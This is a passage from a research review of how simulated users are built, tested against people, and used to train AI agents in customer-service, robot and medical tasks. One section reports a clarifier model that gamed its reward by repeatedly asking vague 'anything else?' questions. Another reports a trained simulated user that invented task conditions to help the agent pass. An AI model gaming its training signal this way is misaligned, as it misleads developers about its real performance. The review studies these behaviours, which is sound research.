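Ma and colleagues also let agents ask questions through forms with menus and input fields. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and GPT-4o as the user, text worked better for the amateur in the airline tasks (0.26 against 0.16), while forms worked better for the user who wanted one question at a time (0.30 against 0.20). Each difference is only five tasks out of 50, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, a benchmark with a single type of user could lead developers to choose a way of asking questions that is wrong for many of their customers.

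### What the differences leave open

None of these experiments can show which simulated user is closest to people. The spread of success rates in the ARGUS tests shows how much the choice of simulated user matters, but those tests don't include the agent's success rate with real retail customers. That rate could be near 33%, near 64% or outside that range.

Choosing the simulated user with the best fidelity score doesn't solve the problem. Real people also volunteer information, so Qwen3.6-35B may resemble them more than Gemma 31B does in this respect, even though its fidelity score in telecom was 0.254 and Gemma's was 0.781. Jain and Sandhu state that their score does not measure human realism.

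Liu and colleagues compared their gate with 999 real conversations between people and a companion agent. People revealed deep concerns more often after the agent had done what the gate requires, as the rules predict. But the researchers found no reliable link between how far the gate had opened and how much people eventually revealed. In a separate test, members of the project team saw a real conversation and two possible next messages, one human and one simulated. They mistook the simulated message for the human one in 37.8% of 360 judgments, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

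### Agents trained with simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train agents, and an agent can then learn to exploit its training partner's habits. Deng and colleagues trained a small model called a clarifier, which decides after each of the agent's tool calls whether to ask the user something. Its reward was the amount by which the answer made the user's true goal more predictable:

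R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is the text of the goal, L is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking the customer only to confirm the exchange scored −0.05 because the answer contained nothing new, while asking about the payment method scored 0.65 because the customer named the gift card.

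In early training runs, the clarifier learned to earn the reward more easily by repeatedly asking whether the user would like to provide any additional information. The standard prompt told the simulated user to reveal its information gradually, so it answered each such question by revealing the next item.

Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter training prompt that instructs the simulated user to answer vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or to ask the agent to be more specific. "No, that's all" is false if the record contains more information. In this case, a less truthful simulated user was better for training because the agent gained nothing by asking vague questions.

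Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with the standard prompt, so it could not rely on the strict user's habits. It raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier based on a larger model asked 2.6 questions and left success at about 23%. They don't report a success rate for a clarifier trained with the standard prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training with the strict one.

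Ma and colleagues adapted agents to simulated users without changing the underlying models. In their method, Communication Policy Evolution, a language model reads records of the agent's conversations and suggests changes to the agent's instructions for communicating. The method keeps a change only if success improves, first on the same batch of tasks and then on a separate set. In all nine set-ups, the resulting instructions matched or beat the best score without them. In software repair, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.140 to 0.214.

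This method can fit an agent closely to its simulated users. For example, one set of new instructions for the airline tasks tells the agent to avoid asking amateur users for specific dates and times. This makes sense with a simulated user that may treat such questions as too technical. But a real traveller with no technical knowledge still knows when they want to fly, and an agent that didn't ask could book the wrong flight.

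The same problem can arise when developers train the simulated user. Zheng and colleagues trained one on conversations in which the agent had succeeded, using an earlier method that rewrites a summary of the user's goal at every turn. On a set of travel and booking tasks, the agent succeeded more often with this simulated user than with a trained version of ARGUS (67.1% against 61.2%), but the simulated user's behaviour score was lower (78.2% against 85.2%). This simulated user sometimes helped the agent by inventing conditions that were not in the task.

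### Testing the trained agents with people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measures how training with different simulated users affects an assistant's performance with people. Every training run started from the same small assistant and used the same method and reward. One copy of the assistant trained with a language model prompted to play a user, and another with a version of that model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

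In the final test, 283 people worked on blog posts, creative writing or personal statements. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one each time. The assistant trained with the prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted user.

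Testing with the training partner alone would not have revealed this difference. Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with several simulated users and had language models score the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the prompted user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
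| Fine-tuned on other conversations, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score equally well when tested with the prompted user, but the one trained with that user scores about ten points lower than the other when tested with either fine-tuned user. Developers who can't afford a study with people could therefore learn something by testing an agent with a simulated user it wasn't trained with.

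Suh and colleagues made the prompted user more realistic by giving it real opening messages and personas, such as an impatient user. Assistants trained with it did somewhat better on a benchmark of real requests, but still worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned user. Using a larger, more capable model for the prompted user brought no significant gain, but using a larger model for the fine-tuned user did produce a better assistant.

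These results come from open-ended conversations without tools, a database or a detailed record. On the benchmark of real requests, the choice between the prompted and the fine-tuned user made the most difference in creative writing, role playing and editing, and no significant difference in mathematics and coding. Like mathematics and coding problems, customer service tasks have definite right and wrong outcomes, so training with a more realistic user may help less there. But unlike most mathematics problems, they depend on getting information from the user. Suh and colleagues leave tests on benchmarks such as τ-bench to future work.

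## People in the simulated user's place: customer service tasks

To find out which simulated user gives the most accurate score, researchers have to put people into the same tasks. Two groups have done this with τ-bench, having participants play the customers while keeping the agent, tasks and success check the same.

### Success rates with people and with models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US adults and used all 165 retail and airline tasks of the original benchmark. Participants saw the written task beside a chat window, typed messages to an agent running on GPT-5.2, and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. Three separate groups worked through the same tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also ran the agent with 31 language models playing the user, of which 27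 were general-purpose and four had been fine-tuned by their developers to imitate users or sound human.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the user. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Luck probably accounts for part of this 14-point gap, since 77.8% is the highest of 31 results. But the human figure, which is based on 495 conversations, is uncertain by only about four points either way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents.

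The four specialised models had the opposite effect, and the agent did worse with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulated user can therefore lower the success rate towards the human level, or below it, for reasons unrelated to how customers behave.

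In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. They gave each participant four of 18 retail tasks. The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and were divided into three age bands. The researchers also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, of whom they found only 22. GPT-4o was both the agent and the standard simulated user.

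The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants and 50.0% with the simulated user, a gap of only about five points. The gap might have been wider if another model had simulated the user. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with different models simulating the user, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

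### A calibration error worked by hand

An average can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel. To detect this, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty before recruiting anyone. They ran each task five times with the simulated user and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. In one task at the hardest level, a customer wants to swap a 500 ml water bottle they recently ordered for a 1,000 ml one. In another, where the agent succeeded in three of the five runs, a customer wants a shorter bamboo skateboard and a different garden hose.

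The calibration error is the average gap between success with people and success with simulated users, taken level by level:

E = Σᵢ wᵢ · |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Because the formula uses absolute values, an overestimate at one level doesn't cancel an underestimate at another.

At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants, a gap of 30.8 points. At the fourth level, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user and 39.0% with people, a gap of 21.0 points. With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is (30.8 + 21.0)/2 = 25.9 points. Comparing plain averages, 30% with the simulated user and 34.9% with people, would have made the simulated user look quite accurate.

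Across all six levels, the error for American participants was 15.1 points. The simulated user made the agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately hard ones.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers sorted them. An agent that would complete a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.7⁵). Some tasks were therefore placed at the hardest level through bad luck, and the agent would have done better on them in further runs, even with the same simulated user. If the tasks' true success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, those with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, and those with three successes would average 57%.

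If we measure from these values, the gap shrinks from 31 points to about 17 at the hardest level, but only from 21 to 18 at the fourth level. The overestimate on moderately hard tasks is therefore the better supported of the two findings, although each level has only three tasks.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by their average success across all the simulated users, which is based on far more runs. They also calculated the calibration error between their groups of human participants, which was 8.1 points. Random variation always adds to this measure, so even a perfect simulated user would not score zero. Seshadri and colleagues don't report a calibration error between groups of people, so it is unclear how much of the 15.1 points they found comes from random variation.

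### Which people the simulated user stands for

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
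| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of AAVE. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 8 percentage points in the youngest age group and 19 in the oldest, though the oldest group had few AAVE speakers. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

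The same simulated user, with its 50% success rate, is the comparison for every group, so a group with which the agent does badly will tend to have a larger calibration error. The errors are therefore not independent evidence that the simulation is unfair. The shared comparison doesn't fully explain them, though, because the Indian participants had the same error as the young AAVE speakers despite a success rate five points higher. Whatever the cause, a company choosing an agent would get a simulated score that is about right for speakers of Standard American English and nearly 17 points too high for older speakers of AAVE.

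Dialect may not be the cause, because the comparison can't separate it from other differences between the two American groups. One group consisted of White participants who reported speaking Standard American English, and the other of Black participants who reported speaking AAVE. In the transcripts, the agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers and 32.2% of those with the simulated user.

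### The User-Sim Index

A simulated user can produce the right success rate without behaving like a customer. Zhou and colleagues therefore built the User-Sim Index, which combines calibration with measures of behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. For each behaviour m, they compare its frequency among simulated users, M, with its frequency among people, H:

Dice = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0/30.0, or 6.7, on this measure. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, for a score of 47.6.

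Averaging such scores gives four components: style, information (how much the user tells the agent and how early), clarification (hedges, expressions of certainty and questions) and reaction to errors (emotion, accusations and changes of approach). The fifth measures how closely people and models agreed when they rated the same conversations in a survey. The sixth is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The index is the plain average of all six.

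| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Survey | Calibration error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

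The row for people compares the human groups with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best total of the 31 models, 76.0, which is the mean of its six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 74.3 and 88.1). More capable models were not reliably closer to people. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the second-lowest total of the 27 general-purpose models, yet its calibration error is as small as the error between groups of people. It is a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for estimating an agent's success rate, but not for studying how agents handle curt or irritated customers. This difference is hard to see from the index total because calibration makes up only a sixth of it. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

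Later researchers have used the index to test new simulated users. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), the benchmark's default simulated user scores 72.0 in retail, while people score 92.5. The highest-scoring simulated user, which follows a fixed pattern of behaviour called Fragment, scores 79.6. The more elaborate method that the paper proposes scores 74.3. *OdysSim* (2026) presents OSim-8B, a model trained to simulate human behaviour, which scores 93.2 for reaction to errors, compared with 93.5 for people.

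The 93.2 is the score for one component of the total. *MIMESIS* (2026) leaves out the survey and totals only the other five components, which alone lowers people's score from 92.7 to 91.75. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same components. A six-component total of 95 would mean that a simulated user resembled people more closely than the groups of people in the original study resembled one another.

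### How the conversations differed

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and zip code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the participant needed eight turns in all. GPT-4o gave the same name and zip code in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. At that point both users had supplied the facts the agent asked for, but they had worded them differently, and the agent may also have been luckier with GPT-4o.

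Some simulated users also include more details in each message than people do. UserLM-8B averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. GPT-4o used hedging phrases like "I think" or "maybe" in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B hedged less than people, in 3.0% of its messages, and expressed certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

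People and models also responded differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation, and the human participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, asked the agent to help find the right one and suggested another place to start. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs.

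Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to this combination of early information, cooperation and lack of frustration. They did not vary these behaviours one at a time, and the effect of early information is doubtful. In UserProxyBench, premature disclosure barely changed the agent's pass rate. The agent also did worse with UserLM-8B than with people, even though UserLM-8B gave it nearly twice as many identifiers per message.

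The participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues were also less polite than the simulated user. Polite words appeared in 19.9% of their messages and 39.2% of the simulated user's. They asked questions in 9.8% of their messages, compared with 18.8% for the simulated user. The number of turns and average message length were similar for both.

### The objection to counting words

Most of these behavioural measures come from word lists and search patterns. A message containing "instead" can count as a change of approach, even when a customer exchanging a product is just making the request, as in "I'd like the red one instead". The counts for reaction to errors also cover all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people would have to label the messages that follow real errors.

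Another problem is that the formula gives rare behaviours as much weight as common ones. On one set of 50 tasks, people asked the agent what it meant in only 0.8% of their messages, but GPT-5-mini scored zero for that behaviour because it never did so. The comparison also uses averages over all conversations, so a simulated user could show frustration as often as people do but at the wrong moments.

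Still, the finding about style has support beyond word lists. A separate classifier judged 70% of the default simulated user's messages to be formal, compared with 52% of people's. The simulated users' ranking on the index also stayed largely the same when Zhou and colleagues tested five of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent.

Even an accurate measure of resemblance may not identify the most useful simulated user. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) examined simulated users of search engines. One common test of their realism is whether a classifier can tell their sessions from human ones. Results on this test barely correlated with whether the simulated users ranked search systems correctly (r = 0.09 over 48 cases). Two measures of distance between simulated and real sessions had stronger correlations, of about 0.4 in absolute value. Search sessions differ from customer service conversations,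 but the result is a reason to check directly whether a simulated user ranks agents as people would. Neither τ-bench study could check this, because each had people talk to only one agent.

### Prompts and personas meant to help

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulated user how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks. Their prompt, based on their own findings, told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

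| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with signs of emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulated user less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But the user also expressed uncertainty twice as often, when the earlier rate had been almost right, and showed emotion less often despite the instruction to show frustration. The calibration error rose by 11 points. With only 50 tasks, the size of that increase is uncertain, but nothing suggests an improvement.

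Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, telling the simulated user to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. This reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In another test, they gave the simulated user a typical name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

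These changes may be partly noise, because the researchers sorted the tasks into difficulty levels again after each new prompt instruction, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level after the politeness instruction. Either way, nobody could have predicted from the prompts which groups would benefit.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tried to match individual people instead of groups. Their method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), converts a finished conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's style and behaviour. A small language model turns the numbers into written instructions, such as how to phrase requests. CUE then adds these instructions and eight examples from similar users to the simulated user's prompt. The researchers trained CUE mainly on customer service dialogues and did not use benchmark scores.

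The test of CUE used 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. For each conversation, a simulated version of the participant attempted the same task on τ²-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent had succeeded in 61% of the human conversations.

| Model playing the user | Gap in success rate, no persona | Gap in success rate, CUE | Outcome match, no persona | Outcome match, CUE |
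|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The outcome match measures how closely the agent's successes and failures with simulated users match those with the participants they simulate. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for successes and one for failures, and 1 is a perfect match. A simulated user that produced successes at random, at the human rate of 61%, would score about 0.50. The best result, 0.62, is modest, particularly since any simulated user can beat 0.50 if some tasks are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone.

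CUE improved results with Gemini, made little difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and made results worse with Llama. It usually did better than other ways of adding a persona, but several of those did worse than adding no persona. One of them, PPol, made Gemini's messages harder for a judging model to tell from a person's, but it also widened the gap in success between simulated users and people from 21 points to 34.

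The test was also retrospective, because CUE had processed the whole human conversation, including what the agent said, before imitating the person. Kantharuban and Mueller trained CUE to ignore the task and the outcome, but acknowledge that some of this information may have leaked through. They did not test whether CUE can predict how the same person would handle a new task.

### A robot that did almost as well with a person

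In some tasks, replacing the simulated user with a person seems to change little. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, trained an agent to control a household robot that fetches and moves objects. The user's instructions are sometimes ambiguous. For example, if the user asks for a snack and the robot finds a loaf of bread and two different donuts, it can ask which one the user wants. During training, Gemini 3 Flash played the user.

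The researchers ran the trained agent on 50 ambiguous tasks with Gemini answering its questions, then again with a human answering them. The human's answers were much shorter, averaging 4.3 words to Gemini's 30.2, but the agent succeeded almost as often, 27 times with the human and 29 with Gemini. The few extra failures occurred mainly when the human's answer didn't fully distinguish the target from similar objects.

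A short answer like "the white donut" can contain everything the robot needs, but the agent in a τ-bench task often has to collect several details and get the customer's consent to an action, so it has more opportunities to misunderstand. The robot also has difficulties that no answer can remove. In a separate review of 53 failures, the most common cause was confusing one object with another (25 failures).

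The result is weaker evidence of a small gap than it appears. With 50 tasks in each condition, the true success rate with the human could plausibly be from about 23 points lower to 15 points higher than with Gemini, a range that includes the 14-point gap Zhou and colleagues found. Mi and colleagues also describe "a real human user", apparently a single person, so their test doesn't measure how much success varies between people.

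### Everyone had the same written task

The τ-bench participants read the same kind of task description as the simulated user and played the customer in it, rather than bringing problems of their own. Seshadri and colleagues told them not to make up information beyond the instructions and allowed them to tell the agent when they were unsure, which is close to the closed-world rule. Each task also supplied an opening sentence with the customer's email address, so participants didn't have to remember how to identify themselves.

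Zhou and colleagues enforced a similar standard after the conversations, using GPT-5 to check whether each participant had followed the task, avoided inventing facts and answered the survey responsibly. They kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which one of the researchers would have kept. The human success rate of 63.6% therefore leaves out some of the people who departed furthest from the record. Including them would probably have lowered the rate and widened the gap.

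Role-playing can also make the agent's success rate with human users too low. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible. The user alone was at fault in 28 of the human failures (62%) and 18 of the simulated ones (40%). Users can easily make mistakes in tasks such as one where the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order costing more than $1,160. The customer wants to split the payment. If that is impossible, they want to cancel the most expensive item, then, if that fails too, switch everything to the cheapest options, and cancel the whole order only as a last resort.

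A participant who skips a step in this list fails the task. A real customer with the same problem would know what they wanted without consulting a list, and it wouldn't be an error if they changed their mind. Some of the difference between people and simulated users may therefore come from how well each follows someone else's instructions, which language models are good at.

The success check adds to this uncertainty because it accepts only the outcome the designers expected. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures. They thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Participants couldn't see the database, so they may have missed some real errors. But the check can also reject a solution that a customer would have been happy with.

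Participants had the record in front of them, so neither study measures what happens when users lack the information or know something the record leaves out. The studies also cannot isolate the effect of answering only from the record, because people and models followed much the same rule. To isolate it, researchers would have to vary the rule for the same people, for example by letting participants improvise in half of their conversations.

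## People in the simulated user's place: medical questions

In the τ-bench studies, people played customers who told the agent what they wanted and left most of the work to it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to do more, because they must describe the symptoms, understand the reply and decide whether to stay at home or call an ambulance. A simulated patient can differ from a person at each step, but only describing the symptoms depends on how it answers from its record.

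### Answering from a case file

A simulated patient's record is usually a case file. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) builds these files from medical exam questions. The agent plays the doctor and starts with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint. It can ask questions before it picks one of the exam's multiple-choice answers. One file describes a 40-year-old woman who can't fall asleep, has lost her appetite and now drinks a glass of wine every night instead of dinner.

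The researchers tested three ways of having GPT-3.5 play the patient:

- *Direct* gives the model the file and the doctor's question, with no further instructions.
- *Instruct* tells it to answer only from the file, to infer nothing and to decline if the file has no answer.
- *Fact-Select* first splits the file into a numbered list of single facts. The model then answers by picking at most two of them, or declines.

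They scored the replies for factuality, which is whether the file supports them, and relevance, which is whether they answer the question. Factuality is

F = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ/nᵢ

Here N is the number of replies, nᵢ is the number of separate statements in reply i, and sᵢ is how many of them the file supports. A reply with one supported and one invented statement scores 0.5. To measure relevance, the researchers turned each fact in a file into a question and checked how closely the reply matched that fact. Human annotators also compared pairs of replies to 500 questions.

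| Simulated patient | Factuality (out of 100) | Relevance (out of 100) | Comparisons won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 | 36.1% |
| Instruct | 62.8 | 78.6 | 37.4% |
| Fact-Select | 89.1 | 79.9 | 63.8% |

The scoring program looks for a sentence in the file with a similar meaning, so a bare "Yes" can count as unsupported even when it is true. Fact-Select has an advantage under this method because it copies sentences from the file. The first two patients' low factuality scores therefore don't mean that they made false statements almost half the time. But some replies were plainly invented. When the doctor asked about changes in medication, the Direct patient claimed to have started insulin the week before, although the file stated that the patient took no medication.

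Copying facts doesn't make the patient sound like a person. If the doctor asks what time the woman goes to bed, the reply is "Patient goes to bed early at night but is unable to fall asleep," where a real patient would probably name an hour.

If no fact fits, the reply is "The patient cannot answer this question, please do not ask this question again." GPT-3.5, playing the doctor, often repeated such questions anyway. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions and their replies from the conversation, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by two percentage points. Removing repeated questions had the same effect. Gaps in the record therefore lowered this agent's score slightly, partly by adding useless exchanges to the conversation.

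### More faithful patients, and more difficult ones

Newer simulated patients keep closer to their files. AIPatient, from *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, uses real hospital records to answer questions with 94.15% accuracy. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model judged 8,210 medical concepts expressed by simulated patients and found 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. The judge agreed well with human annotators overall (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly on 292 concepts in an altered subset (0.24), so these error rates are less certain than the large sample suggests.

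Organising the record helps, as it did with the customer profiles in ARGUS. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient in psychiatric interviews, using either the raw case text or a structured profile. Experts flagged at least one error in 16 of 30 interviews with the raw text and in 4 of 30 with the profile.

Controlling what a patient discloses, and when, is harder. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) reports that the most common problems are oversharing and too little variety in behaviour. The simulator in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) deletes facts from the simulated user's private record once the user reports disclosing them. This tracks what the agent has been told, but it doesn't stop the user from disclosing too much at once.

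*VeriSim* (2026) criticises the "idealized patient", who gives an accurate and complete history as soon as the doctor asks. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), GPT-4o-mini collected less information and made fewer correct diagnoses as the simulated patient became more guarded and harder to understand. But its conversations scored higher for empathy and clarity, possibly because emotional or unclear replies led it to focus more on the patient's feelings.

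Simulated users can also fail when they play difficult patients. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests agents that explain aftercare to patients leaving hospital. Sessions with distrustful simulated patients were nearly eight times as likely to end in an error as those with neutral ones. The researchers attribute this to the simulated patients, which became uncooperative or fell out of character, rather than to the agents.

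To find out which simulated patients are realistic, researchers need real consultations for comparison, but privacy rules make these hard to obtain. *Human-likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore uses conversations with actors who play patients for medical students. Researchers can also give members of the public the same cases as the simulated patients.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

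*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain), and revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to decide what was important.

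Participants imagined they were the patient and answered two questions. First, they chose the healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Second, they explained why by naming all the conditions they considered relevant. Bean and colleagues counted the second answer as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

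The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the whole scenario and the questions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

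The control group did about as well as the people using models on the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. That implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The models' medical knowledge was therefore of little use to the people using them, who would have done at least as well with a search engine.

### The same test with simulated patients

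Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They prompted it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages reasonably short and not invent symptoms. It read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. It had ten conversations for each scenario with each model, 300 in all. The researchers added this comparison after preregistering the human study.

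| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The simulated patients chose the right level of care almost exactly as often as the models alone, and at least 13 points more often than people. They identified conditions 34 points less often than the models alone, so the simulation reproduced part of the drop seen with people, which was more than 60 points.

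The simulated patients varied little, which the averages don't show. In 26 of the 30 combinations of a scenario and a model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. If ten people each independently had a 43% chance of being right, the average in the human study, they would all be right or all be wrong less than 1% of the time. A developer who relied on these simulated patients might conclude that a chatbot always gives safe guidance on gallstones, when some real people would go to hospital and others would stay at home.

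The researchers also tested whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were easy for people. For the level of care, the regression coefficients were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A coefficient of 0.33 means that if simulated patients did 30 points better in one scenario than in another, people did about 10 points better on average. A coefficient of 1 would mean that people also did 30 points better on average, and 0 would mean there was no linear relationship.

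Most of the simulated scores were 0 or 100%, so the coefficients mainly reflect how much better people did in scenarios the simulated patients always got right than in scenarios they always got wrong. The difference was roughly 20 to 33 points. Such extreme scores also make a low coefficient likely. People's success rates varied less, so the coefficient could have been well below 1 even if the simulated patients had correctly separated easy scenarios from hard ones.

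The estimates are also imprecise, because each model was tested on only ten scenarios. The margins of error were 0.25, 0.31 and 0.38, so only the result for GPT-4o is clearly above zero. For naming conditions, the coefficients were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so there is no sign that results with simulated patients predicted results with people.

### Giving information and using the advice

The model might never mention a relevant condition, or the user might leave it out of the final answer. Bean and colleagues searched the human conversations and found that GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of them, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average is about 69%, compared with 94.9% when the models read the scenario themselves. Success therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the models talked with people instead of reading the scenario, and by at least another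 34 between the models' suggestions and people's final answers.

Some of the first loss occurred because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each scenario with each model. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. One user apparently withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it afterwards. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply.

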